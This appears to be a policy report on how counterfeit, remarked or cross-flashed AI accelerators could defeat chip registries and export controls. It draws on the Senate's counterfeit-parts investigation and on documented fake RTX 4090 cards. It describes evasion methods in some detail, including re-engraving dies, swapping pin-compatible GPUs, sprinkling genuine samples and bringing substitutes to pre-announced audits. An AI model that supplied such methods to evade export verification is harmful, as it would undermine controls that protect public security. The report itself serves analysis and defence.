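# Counterfeit, Remarked and Cross-Flashed AI Accelerators as Threats to Chip Registries

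## What a chip registry records and how a false chip could mislead it

A chip registry is a list of individual AI accelerators that records who holds each one and where it is. A government, a manufacturer or a third party could keep the list. An accelerator is a processor built or used for the heavy computation that AI requires. Most accelerators, including the best known, Nvidia's H100, are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally designed to draw images on screens.

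The idea of a chip registry grew out of American export controls. The United States requires a license to ship the most powerful accelerators to certain destinations, especially China. A chip's performance determines whether this rule applies, and a chip that falls under it is called a controlled chip. Smugglers still get around the rule. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says the diversion is indisputable but its exact volume is unknown.

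Each entry in a chip registry records one accelerator. An inspector could go to the recorded address and look for the chip, or a remote computer could query it over the network. Either check is useful only if the device in the rack is the one recorded, and a holder could mislead the registry by presenting something else in its place.

### The layers of an accelerator and their identifiers

People use the word "chip" loosely for a set of nested objects. The innermost is the die, the rectangle of silicon that does the computing. An H100's die measures about 814 square millimeters and holds 80 billion transistors. The die sits in a package, a carrier that connects it to stacks of fast memory and to a grid of contacts underneath. The package sits on a circuit board, which adds power circuits and a small memory chip for firmware. The boards go into a server, which holds eight of them in one common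 H100 design.

Each layer has its own identifier. The manufacturer laser-engraves a part number on the die or the lid above it. On Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, this is AD102-300, where AD102 is the name of the silicon design and the suffix marks the version. Every RTX 4090 of that version has the same engraving, so it can't be used to identify an individual chip. The package also has a code that typically records the production lot and date, and sometimes a tiny square barcode that is specific to the unit. Both markings are usually under the heat sink, so an inspector has to take the board out of the machine and unscrew the cooler to read them.

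The board has a serial number on a label and usually also in its memory, where management software can read it. The server has a separate serial number on its chassis.

Two further identifiers exist only electronically. The device ID is a sixteen-bit number that the computer reads from a GPU and looks up in a table to identify the model. In hexadecimal, the ID is 2330 for the H100 that is installed eight to a server and 2331 for the H100 that comes as a plug-in card. Every unit of a model shares the same device ID, and on some boards the firmware or a few small resistors help to set it. The device key is a secret cryptographic key, unique to each chip and held inside it, that the chip can use to sign messages. Nvidia burns one into each H100 during manufacture and issues a certificate for the matching public key. A chip can use its key to produce an attestation, a signed statement about its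 identity and firmware that an outsider can check against the manufacturer's certificates.

| Identifier | Layer that carries it | What it singles out | How an inspector reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engraved part number | Die or package lid | A model | By eye, with the heat sink off |
| Package code | Package | A production lot, sometimes one unit | By eye, with the heat sink off |
| Device key | Die | One unit | By software, which asks for a signature |
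| Device ID | Die, sometimes with the board's help | A model | By software |
| Board serial number | Board | One unit | From the label or by software |
| Chassis serial number | Server | One machine | From the label or by software |

Disassembling or resoldering hardware can separate these identifiers. If a workshop moves a GPU from one board to another, the engraving, package code and device key move with it, but the serial number and firmware stay with the original board. If a technician removes eight boards from a server, the chassis number still matches the paperwork. A registry keyed to chassis numbers would therefore not show that the boards were gone, and one keyed to board serial numbers would not show that a GPU had been replaced.

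### One die, several models

The silicon alone often doesn't establish which product a chip is, because makers sell one die design as several products.

Chipmakers began disabling parts of chips because of manufacturing flaws. Few dies as large as the H100's are free of defects, so designers include more computing blocks than the product needs. The maker tests each die, shuts off the faulty blocks and sells the die according to what still works. It can also shut off good blocks to sell a cheaper version or stay under a legal limit. It usually does this by burning out fuses, microscopic links in the silicon that software cannot restore.

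The H100's design, GH100, has 144 processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors. The server version of the H100 has 132 enabled, and the plug-in card has 114. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its export limits in October 2023, has 78. The H800, an earlier model for China, kept the H100's arithmetic speed but exchanges data with other chips at less than half the H100's rate. Gaming cards follow the same pattern. The AD102 design has 144 blocks, of which the RTX 4090 uses 128 and the RTX 4090 D, a model for China, uses 114.

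An H100 and an H20 start out as the same type of silicon die, so measuring the die's size would not distinguish them. They differ in the state of their fuses, the memory around the die, the engraving, the firmware and the chip's responses to electronic queries. Some of these are easy to change and others are nearly impossible, so relabelers use more than one method.

A counterfeit part is one whose identity or history someone has misrepresented. This is broader than the everyday meaning, because it includes a genuine chip that a dealer pulled from scrap and sold as new. Remarking means replacing a part's printed or engraved markings with those of another part, without changing the electronics.

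Cross-flashing a graphics board means replacing its video BIOS (vBIOS), the firmware that starts the GPU and describes the board to the computer, with firmware made for another model or for another maker's version. Hobbyists do this to their own cards for innocent reasons, such as raising the power limit. Cross-flashing can't restore burned fuses or add missing blocks, but it may change the name the computer displays. The crudest false part is a dummy unit, a non-working replica that needs no electronics and that a holder shows to inspectors in place of the real equipment.

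### What the list would hold and who would keep it

A registry entry needs at least the chip's identifier, holder and location, and it needs updating whenever the chip changes hands. Proposals from the past few years differ on who should report this information and how much of it the hardware should confirm.

The research group Convergence Analysis studied the idea in a 2024 report, *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*. Under its plan, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, would register high-end chips at manufacture and receive reports of later transfers. The group thought registration at manufacture would be simple to enforce, because Nvidia and AMD held more than 95 percent of the market and BIS would have to deal with only two or three companies. Transfer reporting looked much harder to enforce because US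 law had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves. The government would have to extend the foreign direct product rule, by which the United States claims control over goods made abroad with its technology, and the group expected allies to object.

Convergence Analysis also considered security features on the chip itself, but judged them difficult to implement and probably possible to bypass, and did not expect the government to require them. Without such features, a registry entry depends on the last company's report, and nothing in the hardware confirms it. A false chip would have to pass little more than a visual inspection, and might not be inspected at all.

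Other researchers wanted the chips themselves to take part in verification. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), paired a centralized registry with a location check based on signal delay. The researcher Erich Grunewald explains the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip returns its authenticated identity, and the server times the reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, light could have covered about 3,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Signals in optical fiber travel at roughly two thirds of that speed, which reduces the maximum to about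 1,000 kilometers.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists satellite positioning built into the chip as another option, along with geofencing, which limits what a chip does outside a set boundary. Transformer points out that satellite signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center and are easy to fake. The delay method measures the distance to whatever gives the authenticated answer, so the location it reports can be trusted only as far as the chip's identity can.

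In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposed a lighter form of reporting. BIS would use its existing powers to require notification of every export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Chip designers would add software that an owner could use to prove a chip was not in China.

The CSET report goes furthest on who should be responsible. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen want a single entity to know and verify each chip's intended location, even after several resales. That entity, which might be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties, would in effect be keeping a registry. For verification, they prefer signals of the kind Grunewald describes, with physical inspections to follow up leads, over inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail chips in. They would let companies choose their own methods during a trial period, after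 which BIS could impose one. To avoid conflicts of interest, a third party certified by BIS would run the servers. They also warn that the serious shortcomings of location checks have had too little attention.

Who keeps the registry affects how well it can detect false parts. Only the manufacturer has production records showing which device key belongs to which die and which board it first mounted each die on. A government office with a list of serial numbers can confirm that a number exists, but it needs those records to tell whether the number is on the right board. However, the manufacturer has a conflict of interest, because it would be checking its own customers.

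Nvidia has begun to do some of this itself for one class of customer. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the neoclouds must use the software to prove where their GPUs are.

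Some critics doubt that a government would learn much from a list of chip locations. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an article in Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server. The GPU could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same either way. The objection is fair against a registry that records only locations. It is weaker if the registry also records each chip's holder, though a front company can lie about that as well.

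### The Chip Security Act

No American statute yet requires any of this. The bill that comes closest is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the first version would have required products in export classes 3A090 and 4A090 to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Class 3A090 covers chips, and 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them, so the bill applied to the outer layers as well as the die.

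The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes its main clauses in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have one year from enactment, up from 180 days in the 2025 version, to require a mechanism for every covered product exported that allows "reliable verification" of whether the product has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could involve software, firmware, hardware, location signals, or physical measures such as periodic audits or inventories on site, and Commerce would decide which to use.

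That breadth matters a good deal for false parts. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, presents on-site audits as a way to protect data centers that have no connection to outside networks. No remote server can query the chips there, so the check depends on what the auditor looks at and what equipment the auditor brings. Rehman objects to the word "periodic" because it does not require surprise visits. An operator who knows the date can remove incriminating equipment beforehand. The same notice would also give the operator time to bring in substitutes.

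Within the same year, the committee's version would require Commerce to write a rule under which BIS is told whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a product has stayed out of forbidden destinations. The clause expressly includes evidence of attempts to "spoof" or "falsify" the mechanism. According to Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, an earlier version could not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. Under such a limit, a chip that disappeared from its recorded location would keep working for whoever had it.

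Section 6(c) of the March text would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a registry of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that the registry should be compulsory, partly because inspectors could later use it to verify a treaty. Even a compulsory registry would omit chips that never left the United States.

The bill was close to passage in early December 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that in July supporters had moved to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The House approved its version of the NDAA on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed the chip measures on December 3, in a Politico report relayed by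 *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the three bills needed only his approval to go into the package, which negotiators expected to release within days. The same article describes the Chip Security Act's requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the March wording.

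The bill was still not law on December 6. In remarks his office released that day, Senator Jim Banks urged the Senate to pass the package without delay, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The final wording may differ from the committee's on whether an audit alone is enough and whether Commerce must keep the record, which are the points that matter most here. If the one-year deadline stays in the bill and it becomes law in December 2026, the first mechanisms will not be required until December 2027.

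### Two ways to break the match

A sound registry matches each controlled chip to its own entry, and deception can break that match in two ways. A holder can present a lesser, dead or dummy part as the registered chip, so that the registry still shows the chip in place after it has gone elsewhere. A smuggler can also pass off a controlled chip as something that needs no entry, so that it is never registered.

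To fill a registry entry falsely, a part must seem better than it is. Commercial counterfeiters have long practice at this because better parts sell for more, but they have little reason to make a chip seem worse or different, as someone hiding a controlled chip would. The evidence on parts passed off as better than they are is therefore older and far more extensive, and much of it comes from people who were trying to buy spares for military aircraft.

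## How chips are remarked, and what the US Senate found in military supplies

In March 2011 the Senate Armed Services Committee, whose chairman was Carl Levin and senior Republican was John McCain, announced an investigation into counterfeit electronic parts in the US military's supply chain. It heard witnesses on November 8, 2011 and published their testimony as *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012). The parts were mostly small components such as transistors, memory chips and voltage regulators, and many had been salvaged from scrap.

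### From scrap board to "new" part

The raw material is old computers and circuit boards, which the United States and other countries ship to China as waste. Much of it goes to Shantou, a city in Guangdong province, where workers take the boards apart by hand and burn the components off them. Thomas Sharpe, vice president of SMT Corporation, a parts distributor with an affiliated test laboratory, spent a day there in July 2008 and described it to the committee. He saw people washing components in a river and drying them on the bank. Elsewhere, women and children sorted sackfuls of components on the sidewalk, where the monsoon rain washed them.

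Next, the workers sand off the part number, the date code (which shows when the part was made) and any marks of quality or speed. They may then cover the scratches with a new coating, a step known as black topping. They also clean up the part's metal legs and sometimes lengthen them. Then they print or engrave the markings of a more valuable part, which may indicate a later date, a faster speed or a wider range of working temperatures.

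The temperature range matters because military-grade chips have to work in extreme heat and cold, and they sell for more than commercial ones. McCain read out a BusinessWeek article in which Lu Weilong, a trader near Shantou, admitted that his employees sanded used commercial chips and relabeled them as military. Lu said the dates on them were "100 percent fake" because the chips were from the 1980s and 1990s and customers wanted chips made after 2000.

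A remarked chip works as it did before, except where heat, moisture or static electricity has damaged it, so it will often work when someone plugs it in. Brian Toohey, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, described a variant in which factories make blank chips and mark them to order, whether or not the chips can perform as marked.

The parts go from Shantou to markets in Shenzhen and other cities, or straight onto the internet. Sharpe also toured the Shenzhen market, where his interpreter told him that 30 to 40 percent of the parts that brokers sold were counterfeit, and that local manufacturers bought them knowingly. The manufacturers saved 70 percent and accepted that up to 15 percent of the parts might be dead. These figures are one interpreter's estimates, but Sharpe himself saw cards in the display cases that openly described how much refurbishment each part had undergone.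 The deception began when a broker sold the same parts abroad as new and unused.

Buyers abroad responded by testing parts, and the counterfeiters adapted. A standard check was to rub the surface with acetone, which dissolves an ordinary black topping. In August 2009 SMT warned the industry about a coating that acetone didn't affect. It later reported two more of the counterfeiters' methods, one in June 2011 for removing markings without needing a new coating, and one the day before the hearing for resurfacing ceramic parts.

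Other sellers exploited the way buyers took samples. Many components come on long reels, and buyers often test a few from the beginning, middle and end. A counterfeiter could cut up a reel of authentic parts and splice the pieces into those places, which is known as sprinkling. In one case, a supplier in China chose 18 memory chips for a distributor to test, and all 18 passed as authentic. The supplier then sold another 10,000 for use by the defense contractor L-3 Communications, whose rules let it accept them without further testing. An inspector would make the same mistake by letting a data center choose which accelerators to open.

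### What the investigators counted

The committee's staff asked some large defense contractors, and some of the companies that test parts for them, to identify cases in which they had found suspected counterfeits. The request covered 2009 and 2010, according to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012). The companies reported about 1,800 cases and a million individual parts.

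The staff picked about 100 cases from these and traced the parts back from buyer to seller through purchase orders, invoices and test reports. More than 70 percent of the trails led to China. Nearly all the others led to Britain or Canada, both known resale points for Chinese parts. China refused to let the staff enter the mainland, so they could not visit sellers there, and the last step in tracing a part could depend on what a broker told them.

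The 1,800 cases include only those that companies caught. They can't be used to calculate a counterfeit rate, because nobody counted the genuine parts the same companies bought, and the number of counterfeits they missed is unknown. Toohey told the committee that some experts put the counterfeit share of the Pentagon's spare and replacement chips as high as 15 percent, but his written statement cites only the BusinessWeek article for that figure.

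An earlier BIS survey of 387 companies and organizations in the military supply chain found that counterfeit incidents rose from 3,868 in 2005 to 9,356 in 2008. The increase could mean that there were more counterfeits or that more people were looking for them.

### One batch of transistors

The committee traced one batch of transistors through every owner. The earliest seller it could identify was Huajie Electronics in Shenzhen, which sold them to Pivotal Electronics, a distributor in the United Kingdom. Pivotal sold them to E-Warehouse in California, and in April 2008 E-Warehouse sold them to Thomson Broadcast in Massachusetts. Thomson later sent them away as electronic scrap, along with 72 pounds of surplus stock.

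The scrap went to Technology Conservation Group (TCG), which was both a recycler and a distributor. The transistors had arrived in what appeared to be their original packaging, so TCG sold them as new. Texas Spectrum Electronics, a defense subcontractor, bought them in July 2010 and built them into filters that block electromagnetic interference. It sold the filters to Raytheon, which installed three of them in night-vision units for the Navy's SH-60B helicopter. One unit went to the USS Gridley, a ship in the Pacific fleet.

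The night-vision unit also contains the laser that targets the helicopter's Hellfire missiles. The Navy told the committee that a failed filter could disable the unit, and that without the unit the SH-60B could not fly surface-warfare missions involving those missiles.

After selling to Texas Spectrum, TCG offered more parts from the same lot to two other customers, and both rejected them because of their condition. A laboratory working for one of these customers identified the parts as suspect counterfeits and notified TCG, which did not tell Texas Spectrum. Raytheon learned of the problem only from the Senate's investigators, and wrote to the Navy on September 8, 2011. In October, Fairchild Semiconductor, whose name was on the transistors, told the committee that it believed they were not its devices.

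Seven companies had handled the transistors before the Navy received them. A register of those sales could have recorded every buyer, seller and date correctly and still listed the parts as Fairchild transistors, because nobody asked Fairchild until the end. A chip registry that relies only on transfer reports has the same weakness, and each honest resale of a fake part already in the record makes its history look more credible.

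### Slow discovery and slower reporting

The memory chips in the C-27J, an Air Force transport plane, were detected because they failed. L-3 Display Systems made the cockpit displays that show the pilot engine status, fuel use and warnings. In November 2010 it noticed that the failure rate of one chip had more than tripled, from 8.5 to 27 percent, and that the same chip had failed on an aircraft in service that June. A test laboratory found a blacktopped surface and other abnormalities. By then L-3 had installed chips from the lot in more than 500 displays, some of them for three other types of aircraft.

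L-3 Display Systems told its immediate customer soon afterward. But the Air Force's prime contractor for the plane, another L-3 division, told the committee it learned of the problem only through the investigation. That division notified the Air Force on September 19, 2011, the day before Senate staff were due to meet the program office.

The chips had come from Hong Dark Electronic Trade in Shenzhen through a California distributor. Hong Dark had supplied L-3 divisions with more than 28,000 parts by the same route. By the time of the hearing, buyers had identified at least 14,000 of those as suspect, and nobody knew whether the rest were authentic. The following January, the Air Force suspended a Shenzhen company that had sold about 84,000 suspect components, according to ChinaFile's *China Top Source Counterfeit US Military Electronics*.

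Boeing took longer to notify the Navy. In December 2009, an ice-detection module failed on the flight line for the P-8A, a Navy patrol plane, and staff found a loose chip inside it. BAE Systems, which made the detection system, examined dozens of other chips from the same lot. They were used parts that someone had probably sanded and remarked, with bent legs, inconsistent markings and some differences in size. BAE had hired a California company, Tandex Test Labs, to find the parts and screen them for counterfeits, but Tandex screened only the first 50 and sent on the remaining 250 or so without inspecting them. BAE warned Boeing in January 2010 that the parts were unacceptable. Boeing told the Navy nineteen months later, on August 17, 2011, after the committee had asked about it.

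Some of the engineers involved thought the danger was overstated. One at Boeing told the committee that many used parts tend to be as reliable as new ones, and the chief engineer on L-3's C-27J program said its system tests would show whether a part worked. Xilinx, which made the original P-8A chips, replied that a reclaimed chip might work at first, but nobody could predict how much life it had left. Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, director of the Missile Defense Agency, agreed that a counterfeit could pass every production test and then fail in the field. His agency had spent nearly $2.7 million replacing suspect memory chips in the mission computers of one missile system.

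The dispute about aircraft was over how long a remarked part would last. For a registry, the problem is that a part can work perfectly and still not be the one in the record.

The vast majority of the 1,800 cases appear never to have reached the Defense Department or the police. The contractors were victims of the fraud, but reporting it meant telling a customer they had delivered bad equipment. A data center that discovers a fake accelerator among its registered ones would be in a similar position, and might also have to explain where the real one went.

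### Sixteen purchases and some invented part numbers

Levin's committee also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency that works for Congress, to buy parts and see how easily a buyer could come across counterfeits. GAO set up a fictitious company with invented employees and a website, and joined two online platforms for military-grade parts. A third platform rejected the company. *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) reports the results.

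GAO asked for three kinds of part. In seven purchases, it asked for rare or out-of-production parts by their real part numbers. In five, it gave real part numbers but specified a manufacture date after the maker had stopped producing the part, so no genuine item could match. In the last four, it gave part numbers that did not exist, which investigators had created by altering the portion of a real number that defines the part's performance.

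None of the 16 parts was legitimate. SMT tested the first twelve purchases and found that all were suspect counterfeits. An independent laboratory may only call a part "suspect" because only the manufacturer can declare it counterfeit. In one order of memory chips, the dies inside came from a competitor of the company named on the outside. On another part, a solvent removed the coating and revealed a different manufacturer's name and part number.

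Eleven of the twelve had the right package dimensions, but all twelve failed a trained visual inspection. The laboratory looked for signs such as mismatched colors and uneven lettering, and it could compare several samples from each purchase. An inspector with a single accelerator would have no other sample to compare it with.

The orders for invented part numbers are the most relevant to a registry. Forty vendors, all in China, offered to supply these parts, and the four that GAO paid all sent something. Richard Hillman, who led the work, told the Senate that vendors were willing to sell parts stamped with nonexistent numbers. GAO acknowledged that vendors may have simply ignored the altered portion of the number. It therefore made up another number with no connection to a real product and asked for quotes on one platform. One vendor offered to supply the part, but GAO did not buy it.

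GAO warned that its sample cannot be used to infer how common counterfeiting is. Its method also favored bad sellers, because it focused on scarce parts and bought from vendors quoting among the lowest prices. Of the 396 vendors that replied to its requests, 334 were in China and 25 in the United States, and all 16 purchases came from China. The purchases showed that a buyer could get a part with almost any marking within weeks, so a marking is evidence only if someone can check it against the maker's records.

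Between 2000 and 2008, Toohey explained, an American customs officer with a suspicious shipment would photograph the chips and send the picture to the company whose trademark they bore. The company looked up the surface codes in its confidential production database, and for almost 85 percent of requests it could tell very quickly whether the chips were counterfeit. In August 2008 customs began blacking out everything in the pictures except the trademark, for fear of disclosing trade secrets, and Toohey's members found that they could no longer tell whether the chips were counterfeit.

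The system also depended on manufacturers' willingness to help. McCain said that independent distributors and laboratories had complained that manufacturers refused most of their requests to authenticate parts. Sharpe's own experience was mixed. A government-run accelerator registry would need the same cooperation.

### Section 818 and the rules that followed

Levin and McCain put provisions based on the investigation's early findings into the National Defense Authorization Act for 2012, which became law on December 31, 2011. In its final report in May 2012, the committee blamed the defense industry's reliance on unvetted independent distributors, according to Stars and Stripes' *Flood of Chinese counterfeit parts put US aircraft at risk, report says* (2012).

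The main provision, section 818, requires covered contractors to report a counterfeit or suspect part within 60 days to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a shared database of faulty parts. They must also run a system for detecting and avoiding counterfeits. With narrow exceptions, they can no longer charge the government for replacing counterfeits they supply. The section also allowed customs officers to resume sharing unredacted photographs and samples with trademark owners.

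The Defense Department turned these requirements into contract rules. According to Crowell & Moring's *Department of Defense Final Rule on Counterfeit Electronic Parts*, the first rule, in May 2014, defined counterfeits to include used parts sold as new and parts with a false grade, serial number, date code or performance. Under that definition, a lesser accelerator bearing the serial number of an H100 would be counterfeit even if all its components were genuine. The Department of Defense (2016) then revised the rules on where contractors may buy parts.

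A general rewrite of defense purchasing regulations kept those rules. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, took effect on February 1, 2026. If a part is still in production or in stock with an authorized source, the contractor must buy it from the maker, from a supplier the maker has authorized, or from a supplier that buys only from those sources. For other parts, the contractor may use suppliers it has approved itself, but it is then responsible for the parts' authenticity. If it has to buy from any other source, or cannot confirm that a part is new, it must have the part inspected and tested.

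Contracts reserved for small businesses do not carry the clause requiring a detection system. Since July 29, 2026, companies that the Pentagon classes as nontraditional contractors have also been exempt from its reviews of purchasing systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *Deconstructing the DFARS Overhaul* (2026). The Pentagon also does not generally collect the country of origin of what it buys. GAO recommended that it study the benefits and difficulties of doing so, but the recommendation was still open in January 2026.

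### Counts since the investigation

Mandatory reporting produced relatively few reports. In *Counterfeit Parts* (2016), GAO counted 526 reports of suspect counterfeits in GIDEP for fiscal years 2011 to 2015, or about 105 a year, whereas the Senate had heard of 1,800 cases from two years. Officials told GAO that reporting had risen while Congress was paying attention and then fallen, partly because contractors had become better at avoiding counterfeits.

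GAO found other reasons to expect a low count. The Defense Department was not checking whether its own agencies reported. One of them, the Defense Logistics Agency, required much stronger evidence than the Navy did before filing a report. Agencies also usually restricted their reports to government readers, so contractors didn't see the warnings.

More recent figures come from ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts from the electronics trade. ERAI recorded 768 suspect counterfeit or otherwise nonconforming parts in 2022, 786 in 2023 and 1,055 in 2024. Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* attributes 248 of the 2024 parts to a single batch of counterfeit fan assemblies that the US government reported in May. (It gives the year's rise as 25 percent, though the two totals imply 34.) The number fell to 748 in 2025, according to Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*. Excluding the fans,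 the annual total stayed between 748 and 807 from 2022 to 2025.

About 69 percent of the 2025 parts were suspect counterfeits, and the others had only failed some test. Sixty percent of all the parts reported were obsolete, but 36 percent were still in production, so counterfeiters do not target only obsolete parts. Of the suspect counterfeits, 24 percent had passed electrical testing, 12 percent had failed it, and the rest had no electrical result on file. Akhoundov thinks the share that would pass is higher, because companies often leave successful results out of their reports.

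ERAI's totals depend as much on how often people report counterfeits as on how much counterfeiting occurs. Independent distributors and test laboratories supplied about 80 percent of the 2025 reports, while original component makers supplied only 4 percent. One maker, Omnetics, found that distributors in China were offering more of its product than it had ever made. A registry of every genuine unit would immediately reveal such an excess, but it would be less effective against a counterfeit that uses a genuine unit's serial number.

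### How far the comparison holds

Accelerators sell for far more than most of these parts. In the best-known prosecution of the period, the administrator of VisionTech, a Florida company, went to prison. VisionTech took in nearly $16 million from almost 60,000 counterfeit chips, or roughly $270 each, while an H100 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. A buyer who pays that much will normally run the chip and measure its speed, but no one tests every transistor in a helicopter this way. The high price also lets a counterfeiter spend more on each unit.

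Counterfeiters also have less raw material for fake accelerators. Shantou's workshops relied on a large supply of old boards and on many different chips sharing the same plain black package. Accelerators are few and recent, and an old processor with a sanded lid would not look like an H100.

Most of the military parts also had no individual identifier. A date code covers a whole production lot, so a counterfeiter could print one plausible code on thousands of chips without creating a duplicate that anyone would notice. Each accelerator, by contrast, has its own serial number, and each H100 also has its own device key. The military cases show that printed markings alone prove little, but they provide almost no evidence about forging a cryptographic identity.

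The Pentagon went to brokers because it needed parts that their makers had stopped producing. Export controls put a Chinese buyer of advanced accelerators in much the same position, since the maker can't legally supply the chip and a broker might. Shortages can put any buyer in that position. In June 2026, a panel at CALCE's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026) discussed the return of rationed components and long waiting times.

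The biggest difference is that L-3 and Boeing were themselves the victims. They wanted their parts to work, and they discovered the counterfeits when displays failed and a chip fell out of its socket. A data center that presents a false part to a registry already knows it is false and only needs it to pass inspection, so no breakdown will expose it later. Detection would depend entirely on the inspector, who sees the part briefly and on the holder's premises.

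ERAI's data are somewhat reassuring about accelerators. Chip sales rose by about a quarter in 2025 while reports of bad parts fell. Akhoundov suggests that this may be partly because high-end AI components, which drove about 35 percent of the growth, are complex and regulated and therefore harder to counterfeit. He does not test this directly, and the distributors and laboratories that supply most of his reports may seldom handle such components. Some complex, expensive chips are still counterfeited. Xilinx, whose programmable chips can cost thousands of dollars, was again the most counterfeited brand on his list, and sellers of used graphics cards have re-engraved GPU dies to pass them off as better models.

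## Fake and rebuilt graphics cards

Repair technicians have filmed themselves taking apart quite a few fake graphics cards, most of which imitate Nvidia's RTX 4090. Nvidia sold the card for gaming, but its GPU is also useful for AI. According to heise online's *Counterfeit GeForce graphics cards*, pictures from late 2023 showed workshops in China dismantling RTX 4090s in large numbers. The workshops moved the GPUs and memory to boards that fit in servers, and had the original boards and coolers left over. The article suggests that forgers now use these leftovers. If so, they start with a genuine board, cooler and stickers, and only have to fill the space where the GPU and memory were.

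### How a GA102 becomes an "AD102"

The usual substitute for the RTX 4090's AD102 die is the GA102, used in the best gaming cards of the previous generation, such as the RTX 3080 Ti and RTX 3090. Nvidia lists the GA102's area as 628.4 square millimeters and the AD102's as 608.5, a difference of about 3 percent. If both dies were square, their sides would differ by 0.4 millimeters. Someone looking at the die from above can't see that the AD102 has 76.3 billion transistors and the GA102 has 28.3 billion, or that the RTX 4090 does about twice as much arithmetic per second as the fastest GA102 card.

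Small balls of solder join the contacts under a GPU's package to pads on the board. Before the RTX 4090 came out, the German site Igor's Lab reported that the GA102 and AD102 were also pin-compatible, meaning that their contacts line up. A worker can therefore solder a GA102 onto an RTX 4090 board without altering either. Tom's Hardware, relaying the report, wrote that the pin compatibility might be a first for high-end GPUs of different generations.

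It is much less clear whether the resulting card could ever run. Igor's Lab later explained that an AD102 would not run on RTX 3090 Ti boards, which lack some of the circuits it needs, but that a GA102 would run, with limits, on the evaluation boards for the new generation. UNIKO's Hardware, a Chinese-language hardware site, says that RTX 30 dies cannot work on RTX 40 boards at all because the dies need different circuits. Both may be right, because evaluation boards differ from retail cards. Compatibility probably doesn't matter to the forgers, since UNIKO's Hardware says the dies they use are already dead.

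The forger relabels the chip much as Shantou's workshops sanded and re-marked cheaper parts, but a graphics card's die has no plastic over it. The forger polishes the bare silicon until the engraving disappears, then laser-engraves "AD102-300-A1". Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* notes that this can damage the chip and that the cooler will no longer press on it properly.

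Forgers relabel the memory in a similar way. An RTX 4090 has twelve GDDR6X memory chips, which come in the same packaging as several other types of graphics memory. Repair shops have plenty of chips of those other types, including some that no longer work. The forger removes the old markings with acid or by polishing, then prints GDDR6X markings in their place.

### The cases, 2024 to April 2026

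In 2024, Northwest Repair, an American repair business, found one of these cards, an Asus TUF RTX 4090 that looked new and still had its protective film. The die's engraving was right, but a resistor on the package was in the wrong place for an AD102, and the solder was not the usual kind. At least one memory chip held 256 megabytes instead of 2 gigabytes and was not GDDR6X, according to TweakTown's *There's a new GeForce RTX 4090 scam*. Tom's Hardware concluded that whoever built the card never meant it to work.

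In March 2025, a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili opened a Palit RTX 4090 that had cost 3,800 yuan, or about $530. The hardware news site TechSpot reported that the outside showed no damage and the engraving was expertly done. But one capacitor beside the die was out of position, and UNIKO's Hardware noticed that the surrounding capacitors all followed the RTX 3090's layout. The memory chips had no labels. The card did not work, and neither did a second one described by heise online. Heise added that nobody knew whether working fakes were in circulation, or whether they could pass as genuine in GPU-Z, a program that displays a card's model and specifications.

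Counterfeiters also use this method on smaller dies. UNIKO's Hardware describes a fake RTX 4080 Super with the correct part number on its die. The repairer who received it matched the capacitors to those of a laptop RTX 3060, a far weaker GPU.

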